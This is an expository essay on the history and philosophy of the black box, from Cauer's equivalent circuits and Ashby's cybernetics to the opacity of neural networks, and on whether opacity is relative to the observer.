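# The black box from Ashby to deep learning: does opacity belong to the system or to the observer?

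## What a black box is, and what is in dispute

A black box is a system that an observer studies only through its inputs and outputs. Electrical engineers worked with the idea before it had a name. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took it up in the 1950s, and the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed a full theory of it. Today the phrase is used most often about artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because their developers often cannot explain how they arrive at an output. In all these uses, "black" means that someone does not know, or does not ask, what happens inside. Writers disagree about whether this is a fact about the box alone or about the box and its observer.

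### The basic terms

A drinks machine in a railway station illustrates the basic terms. The machine is the system, a part of the world that someone has marked off from its surroundings to study. A traveller standing in front of it is the observer. The coins and button presses are inputs, and the can, the change and the display text are outputs. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines an input as any event outside an object that modifies it, and an output as any change the object produces in its surroundings. By that definition, a kick is also an input, and the warm air behind the machine is an output, though the traveller will probably not notice it. Observers therefore differ in which inputs they can set and which outputs they can tell apart, as well as in their knowledge, their tools and how much they can calculate.

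Suppose a can costs two coins. If the traveller presses the button after inserting one coin, nothing happens, but after two, a can drops. The same press had two different results, so something inside the machine must have differed. This is the machine's internal state, here the number of coins it has counted since the last sale. The traveller cannot see the count but can work it out from the order of events, so anyone who studies a machine from outside has to record its inputs and outputs in sequence.

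An observer's access consists of the parts of a system that the observer can read or change. The technician who refills the machine has a key and can reach the coin counter and the wiring, while the traveller can reach only the slot, the buttons and the tray. The technician may still ignore the wiring and check only that two coins produce one can. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this the behaviouristic method of study, because it leaves out the object's structure, and contrasted it with a functional method, whose main goal is to study that structure. Their definition of the behaviouristic method does not require the structure to be hidden.

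### From terminals to black boxes

Engineers had been describing electrical circuits in this way for decades. *Equivalent Circuits of Linear Active Four-Terminal Networks* (1948) reports a theorem that G. A. Campbell proved in 1911 about passive networks, which are circuits without a power source of their own. If such a network has one pair of input terminals, one pair of output terminals and a finite number of invariable parts, it behaves at its terminals like a simple circuit in the shape of a T or a Π. An engineer who cares only about the terminals can therefore replace the network with the simple circuit.

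In his doctoral thesis of 1926, the German mathematician Wilhelm Cauer started from the behaviour an engineer wants at the terminals and asked which circuits would produce it. There is usually more than one. A single resistor of 100 ohms and two resistors of 50 ohms in series draw the same current from the same battery, and no measurement of voltage and current at the two ends will tell them apart. Cauer, Mathis and Pauli (2000), in *Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer*, explain how he generalised this. He described a circuit's internal loops by a table of numbers, a matrix. The impedance at the terminals, which is the ratio of voltage to current at each frequency, is then the determinant of that matrix divided by the determinant of a smaller part of it. Certain changes to the internal loops multiply both determinants by the same factor, which cancels and leaves the impedance unchanged. (The word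 "black-box" in their account is their own later description.) An observer confined to the terminals can learn what the circuit does but can never learn which of the equivalent circuits is inside, although someone who opens it can.

The name "black box" came out of the Second World War. At the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar, engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in cases with a black-speckled finish. The historian Galison (2001) writes in *Pragmatism at War* that the physicists who joined them first meant to solve the equations of electricity and magnetism for the hollow copper parts that carried the radar waves. The shapes were too complicated, and by the time a physicist had understood one, the engineers wanted a different one. So the physicists adopted the engineers' approach. A radio engineer replaces a loudspeaker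 on paper with an equivalent circuit that has the same inputs and outputs, without calculating how the loudspeaker's cardboard vibrates. Nothing was hidden from the physicists, who had the copper parts in front of them and knew the laws that governed them. They treated the parts as black boxes because a full solution would have taken too much effort and their work did not need one.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, was meanwhile building a device to predict the flight of enemy bombers from the statistics of how their pilots flew. In a letter of June 1942 he described a kind of communication engineering in which the engineer first specifies what an instrument does between its four terminals, and only then considers "the actual constitution of the apparatus in the box". Galison (1994) argues in *The Ontology of the Enemy* that the predictor and the engineering ideas around it, including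 black boxes, became Wiener's model for a cybernetic understanding of the universe. Other cyberneticians adopted the idea from the engineers during the 1950s and 1960s, with Ashby doing so from January 1951. Petrick (2020) finds in *Building the Black Box* that they understood it differently for each of their scientific purposes.

Wiener defined "black box" and "white box" in a footnote to the preface he wrote in 1961 for the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), where he admitted that the usage of the terms was not well settled. A black box is a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input, but for which "we do not necessarily have any information" about the structure that performs it. A white box is a similar apparatus in which we have built in the relation between input and output according to a definite plan. Wiener used the two terms to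 describe a procedure for copying a black box's behaviour. An experimenter feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and a white box, multiplies their outputs together, and averages the product over time. The average gives the proportion in which that white box should enter the copy. Repeating this for a set of white boxes and connecting them in the right proportions produces an assembly that behaves as the black box does, although its internal structure "may be vastly different".

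Wiener defined the black box by what "we" may not know and the white box by how "we" built it, so the two definitions are not exact opposites. Read literally, they allow the same device to be a white box for the engineer who designed it and a black box for a colleague who finds it on a shelf. Wiener did not remark on this, and it made no difference to his procedure.

### Why a network that anyone can read still counts as a black box

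A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and numbers come out, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The calculation passes through layers of small steps called units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a separate number called a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant), and applies a simple rule to the sum, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. The numbers that the units pass on are called activations.

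Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and no constant. Inputs of 6 and 2 give 3 − 2 = 1, so the activation is 1. Inputs of 2 and 4 give 1 − 4 = −3, which the rule turns into 0. The activation depends on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Developers choose the number of layers and the rule, but a training program sets the weights. The weights start out random, and the developers run the network on examples for which they know the right answer. For each weight, the program works out whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, moves the weight a little in the better direction, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that developers in machine learning therefore have limited influence on how their systems solve a problem. This is an advantage, because the methods often find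 subtle solutions that more traditional ones would miss. It also partly explains why the paper calls the resulting systems "characteristically opaque".

Someone who has the finished network on a disk can read every weight, run any input through it and print every activation, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they are for. A developer can see that the weight between two particular units is 0.031 without knowing whether that connection helps to tell cats from dogs or does nothing useful. A single value also means little by itself. With the rule described above, one can double the constant and all the weights that lead into a unit, halve all the weights that lead out of it, and get exactly the same outputs. This is Cauer's situation again, with many possible interiors for one behaviour, and a large language model has billions of weights. Boge (2022), as reported in *Black Boxes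 in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), distinguishes opacity about how a deep network learns from opacity about what it learns.

"Black box" now covers two situations that are better kept separate. A customer who reaches a model over the internet and sees only its replies has a black box in the engineers' sense. A developer with the weights does not, because the developer can study the inside. But the developer still lacks knowledge of the model's workings that some purpose requires, such as predicting where the model will fail. This lack is called opacity. The traveller at the drinks machine has a black box without opacity, because buying a drink requires no knowledge of coin counters.

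### Whose property opacity is

Hardly anyone denies that developers are sometimes in this position. The dispute is over whether opacity is a relational property, which a network has only with respect to something else, or a property the network has by itself. A town's distance from London is relational, while the number of houses in the town is not. If opacity is relational, "this network is opaque" is incomplete until someone adds to whom and for what purpose.

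Much current writing is worded as if opacity belonged to the system. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) allows that some shallow algorithms "may be inherently interpretable". *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), a history of explainable AI, describes transparency as the property of an algorithm that is directly comprehensible, without saying to whom. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) criticizes the black box metaphor for presenting algorithms as opaque "things-in-themselves", independent of human perception and intervention. Yet the definition this last paper takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale does mention observers, because "we" observe the inputs and outputs and "we" cannot tell how one becomes the other. The wording probably does little to settle the dispute, since people also call a book difficult without meaning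 that its author found it hard to follow.

*Building the Observer into the System* (2014) describes the black box of classical cybernetics as a system that observers can access only from the outside. Its formal definition is stricter, requiring that *no* observer can have more information about the system, guesses aside, than a finite list of observed inputs and outputs contains. The drinks machine doesn't meet this definition, because the technician knows more about it than any such list contains. A system that does meet it is opaque to everyone, so asking "to whom?" no longer distinguishes one observer from another. One of the harder points in the dispute is whether opacity to every possible observer would still be a relation or would amount to a property of the system.

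The main argument for the relational view is that opacity can disappear while the system stays the same. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* cites the philosopher of science N. R. Hanson, who distinguished stages in which a scientific theory begins as a black box, becomes a grey box when some structure is discernible, and ends as a glass box. Scientists get from the first stage to the last by learning, and the part of nature they study need not change. Defenders of the non-relational view can reply that opacity also disappears if the developer stays the same and a network of four billion weights is replaced by one with four, so the system must contribute something. Relationalists will accept this, because a relation depends on both of the things it relates. The two sides still disagree about whether the system's contribution alone should be called opacity. The literal meaning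 of the word is of limited help, since a brick wall is opaque to visible light but lets much of a radio signal through.

### What causes opacity

According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Jenna Burrell (2016) lists three reasons an observer may lack the knowledge: the scale and complexity of the system, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Opacity that comes from illiteracy or secrecy is extrinsic, because these lie outside the system. Intrinsic opacity is what remains when a trained observer has full access, and people attribute it to the system's own structure, usually its scale and complexity. Because "intrinsic" sounds like a synonym for "non-relational", writers easily slide from "the cause lies in the system" to "the property belongs to the system alone".

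A sealed device shows that the slide is a mistake. A steel case has a button and a lamp that lights at every third press. Its maker wired a small counter inside and welded the lid shut. A stranger who presses the button for a minute can predict the lamp perfectly, but only the maker can say how the case works. If the stranger needs to repair the device, it is opaque to the stranger but not to the maker. The cause is extrinsic, because it consists of the lid and perhaps the stranger's inability to read circuits. Cutting the lid off and teaching the stranger some electronics would remove the difference between them.

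Now suppose that the maker never designed the circuit. Instead, a computer tried random wirings of several thousand parts and stopped at the first one that lit the lamp at every third press. The maker has the complete wiring diagram and understands every part on it, but still cannot say how the circuit counts to three. The opacity now comes from the circuit's structure, so by the definition above it is intrinsic. But it could still be relational. A suitcase full of lead is too heavy for a child to lift because of the lead, yet "too heavy" still describes the suitcase in relation to the child, since a crane can lift it easily. The maker may be in the same position as the child. If an engineer with better software can find the three-step counter in the same diagram, then the same wiring is opaque to the maker but not to the engineer. Someone who holds the non-relational view will answer that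 the wiring was tangled no matter who was looking, and that "opaque" was meant to describe the tangle.

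## Ashby's definition, from the 1951 journal to the 1956 book

Whether the tangled circuit is opaque in itself or only to its maker depends partly on what anyone can learn by studying a device. Ashby worked on that question for about five years, first in a private journal and then in a book. The problem of the black box appears in the journal well before the idea that its obscurity depends on an observer.

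### The journal

Ashby started the journal in 1928, while he was a student at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. According to the British Library (2016), he kept it to relax and used it for private interests, including advanced mathematics. By 20 January 1951 he had reached page 3075. The website ashby.info, which reproduces the journal, lists a meeting with Wiener and the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter under that date. In the epistemology section of his index, also on ashby.info, Ashby recorded that he "first considered" the theory of the black box on the next page, 3076.

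The index does not show whether Wiener raised the problem, but he and Ashby were exchanging views at the time. *Volume 13 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* records a disagreement with Wiener about how often Ashby's machine DAMS would fall into repeating cycles and, a few pages later, summarises Wiener's opinion of "absolute" systems. Ashby called a system absolute if its present state determines its next state. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) includes a photograph of Ashby, Grey Walter and Wiener together at a 1951 congress in Paris, and the meeting may have taken place there.

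An index heading is weak evidence of what Ashby wrote on the page, since he could have chosen the heading later. The phrase "first considered" also appears beside four pages on his index card, which ashby.info reproduces as *Black box, problem of the*. One page is from 1951, one from 1953 and two from 1954, so he apparently started afresh more than once.

In his headings and summaries for the black-box pages of 1951, Ashby never makes the box's obscurity depend on who is studying it. The closest he comes is a summary three pages after the January entry, about the knowledge one can obtain "when only some of the variables are observable", which concerns incomplete access but mentions no observer. Asaro (1999), *Bibliography*, lists two publications by Ashby for that year. They are "Homeostat", named after a self-regulating machine he had built, and an eight-page article that a library catalogue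 credits to Vallée and Ashby (1951), *Statistical Machinery*. Neither title mentions a black box, so there is no good reason to date the observer-relative account to 1951.

Ashby's summaries, which are on ashby.info, first mention observers in 1952. In June he wrote that a variable "is" whatever a particular system, "perhaps ourselves", sees it as, and about 21 July that "'Absoluteness' is relative to an observer". The second remark is about whether a system looks regular and doesn't mention the black box. The two ideas appear together on a 1953 page that he indexed under the black box, whose summary is about the relation "observer A cannot distinguish x from y" (ashby.info lists these pages by year). By then he had decided to write an introduction to cybernetics, apparently at his father's suggestion, according to his *Personal notes*.

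### The sealed box and the experimenter

Ashby (1956) begins the black box chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* with an engineer who receives a sealed box. The engineer may apply any voltages or shocks to its input terminals and observe what happens at its output terminals, and must deduce as much as possible about its contents.

Ashby's examples come from practice. A secret, sealed bomb-sight has gone wrong, and someone must decide without opening it whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. A telephone engineer tests for a fault in working machinery that nobody wants to dismantle without good reason. A doctor questions a patient with brain damage, and a child learns which movement of a door handle moves the latch. In several of these cases someone else could see the inside. The people who repair bomb-sights presumably open them, and a locksmith can take the door apart. In the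 preface, however, Ashby describes black box theory as covering the case in which "the system is such that" not all of it is accessible to direct observation. That wording makes inaccessibility a property of the system, although it doesn't specify who is observing.

Ashby proposed to accept the casing, "at least temporarily", in order to ask how an experimenter should proceed and which properties of the contents nobody can discover from outside. Most experimenters regard the casing as a nuisance that delays the answer to "what is in this Box?" Under Ashby's proposal, the contents may therefore be hidden by a physical barrier or by the experimenter's decision not to open the box for now.

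Ashby next connected the experimenter to the box. He assumed nothing about the contents of the box, which might have fallen from a flying saucer. He did assume that the experimenter has certain ways to act on the box, such as prodding it or shining a light on it, and certain ways to observe it, such as with a camera or a thermometer. Because each now affects the other, the box and the experimenter together form a system with feedback.

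Any real object can be acted on, and can affect its surroundings, in indefinitely many ways, so the experimenter has to choose which inputs to use and which outputs to watch. *ashbys experimental method in design* (2017) quotes a passage from *Design for a Brain* in which Ashby made the same point about a pendulum. Someone who studies how the swing depends on the length will ignore the bob's chemical composition, age and degree of bacterial contamination. By selecting a definite number of variables, the experimenter "defines the system". For convenience, Ashby then pictured the chosen inputs as levers and the outputs as dials, with the experimenter sitting before them like an engineer on a ship.

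### From a protocol to a rule

The experimenter now sets the levers, reads the dials, writes both down with the time, and repeats the process. Ashby called this record a protocol. A protocol for the box from the flying saucer might begin with a steady hum at 11.18, a higher note at 11.19 after the experimenter pushed a switch, and a rise in temperature at 11.20 after an accidental push on a button. This stage requires no skill, because someone who knows nothing about the box has no reason to prefer one sequence of inputs to another and may as well choose by throwing dice.

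Suppose a box has a switch with two positions and a lamp that can be red, green or blue. An experimenter records the switch's position and the lamp's color once a second.

| Second | Switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | red |
| 2 | up | green |
| 3 | up | blue |
| 4 | down | red |
| 5 | down | blue |
| 6 | down | green |
| 7 | up | red |
| 8 | up | green |

To find a rule, the experimenter notes which colour followed each combination of switch and lamp. At second 1 the switch was up and the lamp red, and the next colour was green. At second 4 the switch was down and the lamp red, and the next colour was blue. Sorting all seven steps this way gives a smaller table.

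| Switch | Next colour after red | After green | After blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | green | blue | red |
| down | blue | red | green |

Each cell contains a single colour, so the switch and the present colour together have always determined the next colour. Seven steps fill the six cells, so one step repeats an earlier combination and serves as a check. Red with the switch up led to green both at the beginning and at the end. The table reduces to one rule: the lamp moves forward through red, green and blue with the switch up, and backward with the switch down.

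The second table contained only what was already in the first, rearranged. Ashby generalised this into what he called a fundamental deduction, that all the knowledge obtainable from a black box "of given input and output" is what re-coding the protocol can give, "all that, and nothing more". The record is final, even when it conflicts with what the experimenter expected.

The rule covers only what has happened so far. A mechanism that reverses the colours after the hundredth step would have produced the same eight lines. *Darkening the Black Box* (2017), a cybernetic text, concludes that calling a box "whitened" because it repeats its behaviour is an illusion. That is too strong for most purposes, because a machine whose drawings one has read may also break tomorrow. But eight lines are little evidence, and Ashby asked for "a generous length of record".

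If the experimenter had been unable to see the switch, the lamp would have seemed erratic, since red led to green at second 1 and to blue at second 4. Ashby gave two remedies. The experimenter can include more variables, as when a chemist finds that a reaction becomes predictable once traces of chloride are taken into account. Or the experimenter can stop predicting single steps and look for regularities in averages over long stretches of the record.

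Ashby's example has 17 lines, with inputs α and β and outputs *f*, *g*, *h* and *j*. Re-coding the lines gives a table with a cell for each pairing of output and input, and fills seven of the eight cells. The empty cell should show which output follows *g* when the input is β. The box showed *g* only on the first line, when the input was α, and no step in the table leads back to *g*, so more testing with the same two inputs will not fill the gap. If the experimenter had started with β, that cell would be full and, unless β led back to *g*, the cell for *g* with α would be permanently empty. Two people with identical levers and dials could end up ignorant of different things because they pulled the levers in a different order. Ashby indexed several journal pages from 1954 under states that become inaccessible during testing.

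Even with every cell filled, an experimenter would know the box's pattern of behaviour but not what produces it. Ashby described a heavy wheel that turns in a trough of liquid and is driven through a spring, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If one adjusts the circuit to match the stiffness of the spring, the inertia of the wheel and the friction of the liquid, any sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of readings on both output dials. If the middle parts are then covered, no number of tests will tell the two machines apart. Cauer's equivalent circuits were at least all electrical, but here the protocol doesn't even settle whether the hidden mechanism is electrical or mechanical.

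### The argument that obscurity is relative

Ashby did not set out his case for relativity in numbered steps, but one can reconstruct it from the chapter.

1. Whatever an observer learns from a box comes from the protocol.
2. The protocol depends on which inputs the observer sets and which outputs the observer can tell apart.
3. So what remains obscure about the box varies with the observer.

Ashby's claim about learning from the protocol covers only knowledge obtainable *from* the box, so the maker of the welded case, who knows about the counter without pressing the button, is not a counterexample. Ashby also allowed that an experimenter has often met other boxes of the same class and can use that experience to choose better tests. With the claim limited in this way, the case's obscurity still varies with the observer, because the maker and a stranger who press the button equally often have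 the same protocol but know different things about the case.

A more interesting objection is that someone who opens the box seems to learn about its contents directly, without inferring them from inputs and outputs. But Ashby's deduction holds only for a box "of given input and output", and he wrote that an experimenter who takes more variables into account has, in effect, a new box. By that standard, looking at the wiring adds outputs, and touching a wire with a probe adds an input. The observer still learns from the protocol, which now has more columns.

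Some of Ashby's successors drew a more radical conclusion. According to *Darkening the Black Box*, the black box cannot be opened at all. The pattern an observer finds always comes from the interaction between observer and box. Together they form a new whole, which is a black box to its own observer, and so on. The abstract of *Mind and Machine* (2020) credits the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville with elaborating Ashby's idea. It distinguishes this kind of box from the engineer's, which someone can open to reveal its mechanism.

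The separation is useful for reading Ashby, because his bomb-sight is clearly the engineer's kind. He stipulates that someone must judge it without opening it, which would be pointless if nobody could open it. Opening it does only add terminals, but these let the observer see which mechanism is there, when the earlier evidence fitted an indefinite number. A defender of the relational view can accept all of this, since people examining the device with the lid on and with it off are differently equipped observers of the same device.

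But if this defence counts every possible way of finding something out as one more terminal, no discovery could ever be a counterexample to the claim. The claim then means only that people learn about a thing by interacting with it. Hardly anyone would deny that, and it doesn't favour either side, so the case for either one depends on the rest of the argument.

The protocol consists of the observer's inputs and outputs, so it depends on them almost by construction. Ashby's example of a radio set shows that they affect more than the amount of detail. Two parts joined by an insulator are firmly connected mechanically but not connected electrically. Someone who tests the set mechanically will therefore draw a different diagram of its connections from someone who tests it electrically, and both will be correct. Ashby summarised the point in 1954, in *Volume 19 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*: "'Connexion'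 depends on the operations brought to its study."

The observer chooses the columns of the table, but the entries depend on how the box behaves. Two people who apply the same inputs to the lamp box, from the same starting colour, will write down the same eight lines. Even with this kind of relativity, one observer can be right and another wrong, just as one of two people measuring the distance from London to the same town can make a mistake.

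Besides inputs and outputs, an observer contributes some ability to re-code the protocol. Ashby's deduction sets an upper limit, the knowledge one *could* obtain by re-coding, and an observer may fall well short of it. Nobody will miss the rule in eight lines about a lamp, but a rule in eight million lines about a machine with thousands of dials could escape everyone. The maker of the tangled circuit is in this position, even though he has every terminal he could ask for. Ashby recognised that in very large systems either the recording channels cannot carry all the information or the observer is "overwhelmed" by it. He advised settling for partial knowledge that is complete in itself and sufficient for the practical purpose. The premise about the protocol leaves out the observer's ability to re-code, so a better version of the argument would add it.

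With that addition the conclusion follows, provided that "varies" means "can vary", because different protocols sometimes lead to the same rule. For example, an observer who photographs the lamp and one who looks at it will know the same things about the box. Elsewhere in the chapter Ashby went further and denied that a very large system has any unique behaviour "apart from a given observer". He based this claim about behaviour on the different simplifications that different observers can make, and the argument about obscurity does not need it.

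In 1954 Ashby noted in his journal that he could study either the black box or "a set of observers studying black boxes", a remark that ashby.info places on page 4841. Swapping a large network for a small one showed that the box also contributes to what remains obscure, and the second kind of study offers a way to separate its contribution from the observer's. For example, several people could study the same lamp box, one of them working the switch, another with the switch hidden, and a third with only a black-and-white camera. The box cannot cause differences in what they fail to find out, because it is the same for all of them. If none of them can find something out, the cause might be the box, but it might equally be a limitation that they all share.

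## What two observers can learn from the same machine

We must describe exactly what each observer could have learned before we can tell whether a gap in everyone's knowledge comes from the box or from a limitation the observers share. Ashby provided the terms for this description by comparing machines with each other and with simplified versions of themselves.

### Machines with the same pattern

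"Isomorphic" means, roughly, similar in pattern. A photographic negative is isomorphic with its print because squares stay square and parallel lines stay parallel, while light and dark change places. Ashby gave an exact test for machines, using a table for each machine that shows which state follows which under each input. Two machines are isomorphic if renaming alone, with a separate new name for each input and state, can turn one table into the other.

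The lamp box from the previous section moves forward through red, green and blue with its switch up, and backward with its switch down. We can imagine a counter that shows 1, 2 or 3. It counts up while someone holds its pedal down, returning to 1 after 3, and counts down otherwise. If we write 1, 2 and 3 for the colours and "pedal down" for "switch up", the lamp box's table becomes the counter's table.

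The wheel in its trough of liquid and the matching electrical circuit are isomorphic too. If a mechanical system is too heavy to test or does not exist yet, engineers can build the matching circuit and read the answer from its dial. Isomorphism also limits what someone can learn about a closed box. According to Ashby, even a complete table identifies the mechanism only "up to an isomorphism".

The readings may not even settle whether a box's parts affect each other. Suppose a box has two dials whose readings change places every second, so that 5 and 2 become 2 and 5. An observer who records the dials would draw two interacting parts, because each dial's next reading depends on the other dial. A second observer records the sum and the difference of the readings, and gets 7 and 3, then 7 and −3. The sum always stays the same and the difference always changes sign, so this observer would draw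 two independent parts. Both descriptions predict every reading equally well. Ashby gave a more complicated pair of equations with the same feature. He pointed out that the second description takes more than relabelling the dials, since someone has to attach a device that computes the sum and difference of their readings.

### Simplifications that keep a rule

Most observers cannot distinguish all of a machine's states, so they treat several states as one. If the simplified machine's current state still always determines its next state, it is a homomorphism of the original. Ashby's example from arithmetic is the rule that an even number times any whole number is even, while odd times odd is odd. Someone who knows only this rule knows very little about multiplication, but the knowledge is complete in itself, because knowing whether each factor is odd or even is enough to tell whether the product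 is.

A hypothetical machine cycles through four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, changing state every second. It has a lamp and it hums.

| State | Lamp | Hum |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | off | low |
| *b* | on | low |
| *c* | off | high |
| *d* | on | high |

A watcher behind thick glass sees the lamp but cannot hear the hum, and so cannot tell *a* from *c*, or *b* from *d*. The watcher records off, on, off, on, and correctly infers that the lamp changes at every step. This rule describes a two-state homomorphism of the machine.

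A listener in the next room hears the hum but cannot see the lamp, so cannot tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. Writing R for a low hum and S for a high one, the listener records R R S S R R S S. Either R or S can follow R, so one reading does not determine the next. Ashby described an observer in the same position, who had sorted the five states of another machine into two groups. He expected this observer to be dissatisfied with the measurements and to look for finer ones.

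Four states can be sorted into groups in fifteen ways, but only three give this machine a rule without exceptions. One keeps all four states separate, another is the watcher's grouping, and the third puts all four in a single group, so an observer can say only that the machine persists. Ashby listed six groupings that work for a different four-state machine, in which *a* leads to *b*, *b* stays where it is, and *c* and *d* alternate. Observers group states according to what they can see and hear or what they have decided to ignore, but how the machine moves between states determines whether a grouping yields a rule.

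### Memory as a substitute for observation

The listener can get a rule without finer measurements by using the last two readings.

| Last two hums | Present state | Next hum |
|---|---|---|
| R, then R | *b* | S |
| R, then S | *c* | S |
| S, then S | *d* | R |
| S, then R | *a* | R |

This rule has no exceptions, and each pair of readings belongs to exactly one state. The four pairs follow one another in a cycle that is isomorphic to the full machine, so the listener can recover the order of all four states, even though the listener's first rule failed. The watcher can't recover that order despite having a rule that never failed, because the lamp's record after *a* is the same as its record after *c*, however long the machine runs. If both observers arrive while the machine is running and have the table of lamps and hums, the listener will know whether the lamp is on after two readings,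 but the watcher will never be able to tell whether the hum is low or high.

A rule that always works is therefore no evidence that an observer has found all of a machine's states. For this machine, an exception is a better sign that the observer can find them all. In each of the twelve groupings where a single reading isn't enough to predict the next, the last two or three readings are, and the resulting rule reveals the whole cycle.

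Ashby generalised from cases like the listener's. Observers who cannot predict a determinate system because they see only part of it may be able to predict it by taking its past into account, which amounts to assuming that it has some form of memory. His example was a calculator with a magnetic tape. Ten minutes ago an operator either closed a switch, which magnetised a spot on the tape positively, or left it open, which magnetised the spot negatively. The calculator will now produce a 1 if the spot is positive and a 2 if it is negative. An observer who can examine the tape can predict the result from the machine's present state, while one who cannot has to ask what happened at the switch ten minutes ago and will insist that the machine has a memory. Ashby thought the two do not really disagree, because one means the calculator with its tape and the other means the calculator without it.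 He concluded that memory is a relation between a system and an observer.

Ashby also applied this to animals. A visitor sees a friend's dog run to a corner and cringe when a car passes, and the friend explains that a car ran it over six months ago. People then say that the dog "has" a memory, the way it might have a patch of black hair, and may start looking for the memory as if it were an object.

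The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, whose laboratory at the University of Illinois Ashby later joined, also rejected memory as a store in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), but for a different reason. He argued that if the brain kept its experiences like pictures in a catalogue, something would have to find the right picture when Uncle Joe came through the door, and it would need its own memory to know where the picture was. His objection is about how a brain could work, whereas Ashby's is about what an observer is doing when they mention the past.

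Ashby stated his conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. He first wrote that memory is "not a wholly objective property" of a system, and shortly afterwards that it is no objective thing that a system has or lacks. His argument supports only the weaker form. The switch's history helps to predict the result only because it left a trace on the tape, so if someone wipes the tape, that history becomes useless to everyone. The machine keeps the trace no matter who is looking, but only an observer who cannot see it needs to mention the past.

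### What no outside experiment can settle

The mathematician Edward F. Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, published in 1956, the same year as Ashby's book, proves several limits of this kind. A sequential machine has a finite number of states, moves between them as inputs arrive, and shows an output that depends on its present state. Moore calls two states indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Two machines are indistinguishable if every state of either one is indistinguishable from some state of the other. If someone disconnects the hum, for example, no experiment from outside can tell the four-state machine from a two-state flasher.

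One can find such duplicates without trying every input sequence. The states are first sorted into groups by their output. Any group whose members move to different groups under the same input is then split, and this is repeated until nothing splits. Unless all the outputs are the same, the first reading gives at least two groups, and each further reading adds at least one or the process ends. Four states therefore take at most three readings to separate. In general, if two states of a machine with *n* states give the same outputs for *n* − 1 readings whatever the inputs, they always will.

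Moore also proved that if every state of a machine can lead to every other, then among all the machines that nobody can tell apart from it there is a single smallest one, ignoring the names of its states. Engineers can build that smaller machine instead. *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955), which drew on Moore's work before his own paper appeared, explains his theory and then gives a procedure for reducing circuits.

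Whether an observer can tell two machines apart depends on what counts as output. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) discusses two machines that an experimenter imagined by the computer scientist Robin Milner cannot tell apart. It attributes this to their design as black boxes, which reveal only whether a sequence of symbols belongs to a certain set. If the machines revealed more, the experimenter might be able to distinguish them.

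An experimenter may also be unable to determine which state a machine started in, even with its complete table and no duplicate states. The following machine has a lamp and two buttons.

| State | Lamp | After the left button | After the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | off | *s* | *r* |
| *q* | off | *p* | *r* |
| *r* | off | *s* | *s* |
| *s* | on | *q* | *q* |

Suppose the lamp is off, so the machine is at *p*, *q* or *r*. Pressing left takes both *p* and *r* to *s*, and nothing afterwards can depend on which of the two the machine was in. Pressing right takes both *p* and *q* to *r*. Either press destroys a distinction that the other would have revealed. Two copies of the machine in the same state would solve the problem, since the experimenter could press left on one and right on the other. Ashby noted that psychologists do something similar. An animal that has learned a task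 cannot return to its untrained state, so psychologists use another animal of the same species.

After someone presses the left button, the lamp shows which state the machine is in, lit for *s* and dark for *p*. But if the lamp is lit, even taking the lid off will not reveal whether the machine started in *p* or *r*, because both lead to *s*. Only someone who had looked inside before the press would know. What observers can learn therefore depends on when they had access as well as what they had access to.

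An experimenter who has found Moore's smallest machine still doesn't know the wiring. Ashby reports a result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that indefinitely many networks of switches can produce any given behaviour. A relay is an electromagnet that opens or closes contacts. If current should flow between two terminals only when two relays, X and Y, are both on, one contact from each relay, wired one after the other, will do this. So will the same two contacts followed by a second contact from X, since both X contacts close at the same time. One can also add a side path with one contact that closes when X comes on and another that opens when X comes on, because current can never get through both. One can add any number of such paths. This is how the maker's tangled circuit could behave like a simple three-step counter.

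### How fast the possibilities grow

A box with two switches and two lamps has four possible inputs and four possible outputs. If it has no memory, a given input always produces the same output. Each of the four inputs can produce any of the four outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible rules. An experimenter who knows that the box has no memory can find the right one with four tests.

Suppose the box also has four internal states that nobody can see from outside. Its output and next state depend on its input and current state, so its table has 4 × 4 = 16 cells. Each cell holds one of 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of output and next state, so there are 16¹⁶ possible tables, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a million tables a second would need about 585,000 years to check them all. With ten inputs, ten outputs and ten states, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible tables.

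These numbers are counts of labelled descriptions, many of which describe the same behaviour. There are 24 ways to assign four names to the four internal states, and swapping the names changes the table but not the box's behaviour. Each of the 256 rules without memory also appears in 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, of the larger tables. In these tables the box may move between states, but it responds to a given input the same way in every state.

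An experimenter also doesn't have to check the tables one at a time. A reading with four possible results can, at best, cut the number of candidate tables to a quarter, so thirty-two readings could reduce 4³² to one, though a real experiment is unlikely to go that well. But someone who opens the box and sees its internal states could fill the sixteen cells in as few as sixteen steps, if the machine happens to reach a new cell at each step.

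Cyberneticians, following von Foerster, call a machine trivial if it always gives the same output for the same input, and non-trivial if its output also depends on an internal state that earlier inputs have changed. A non-trivial machine can still be easy to understand, as are a lamp that lights at every third press and a drinks machine that counts coins.

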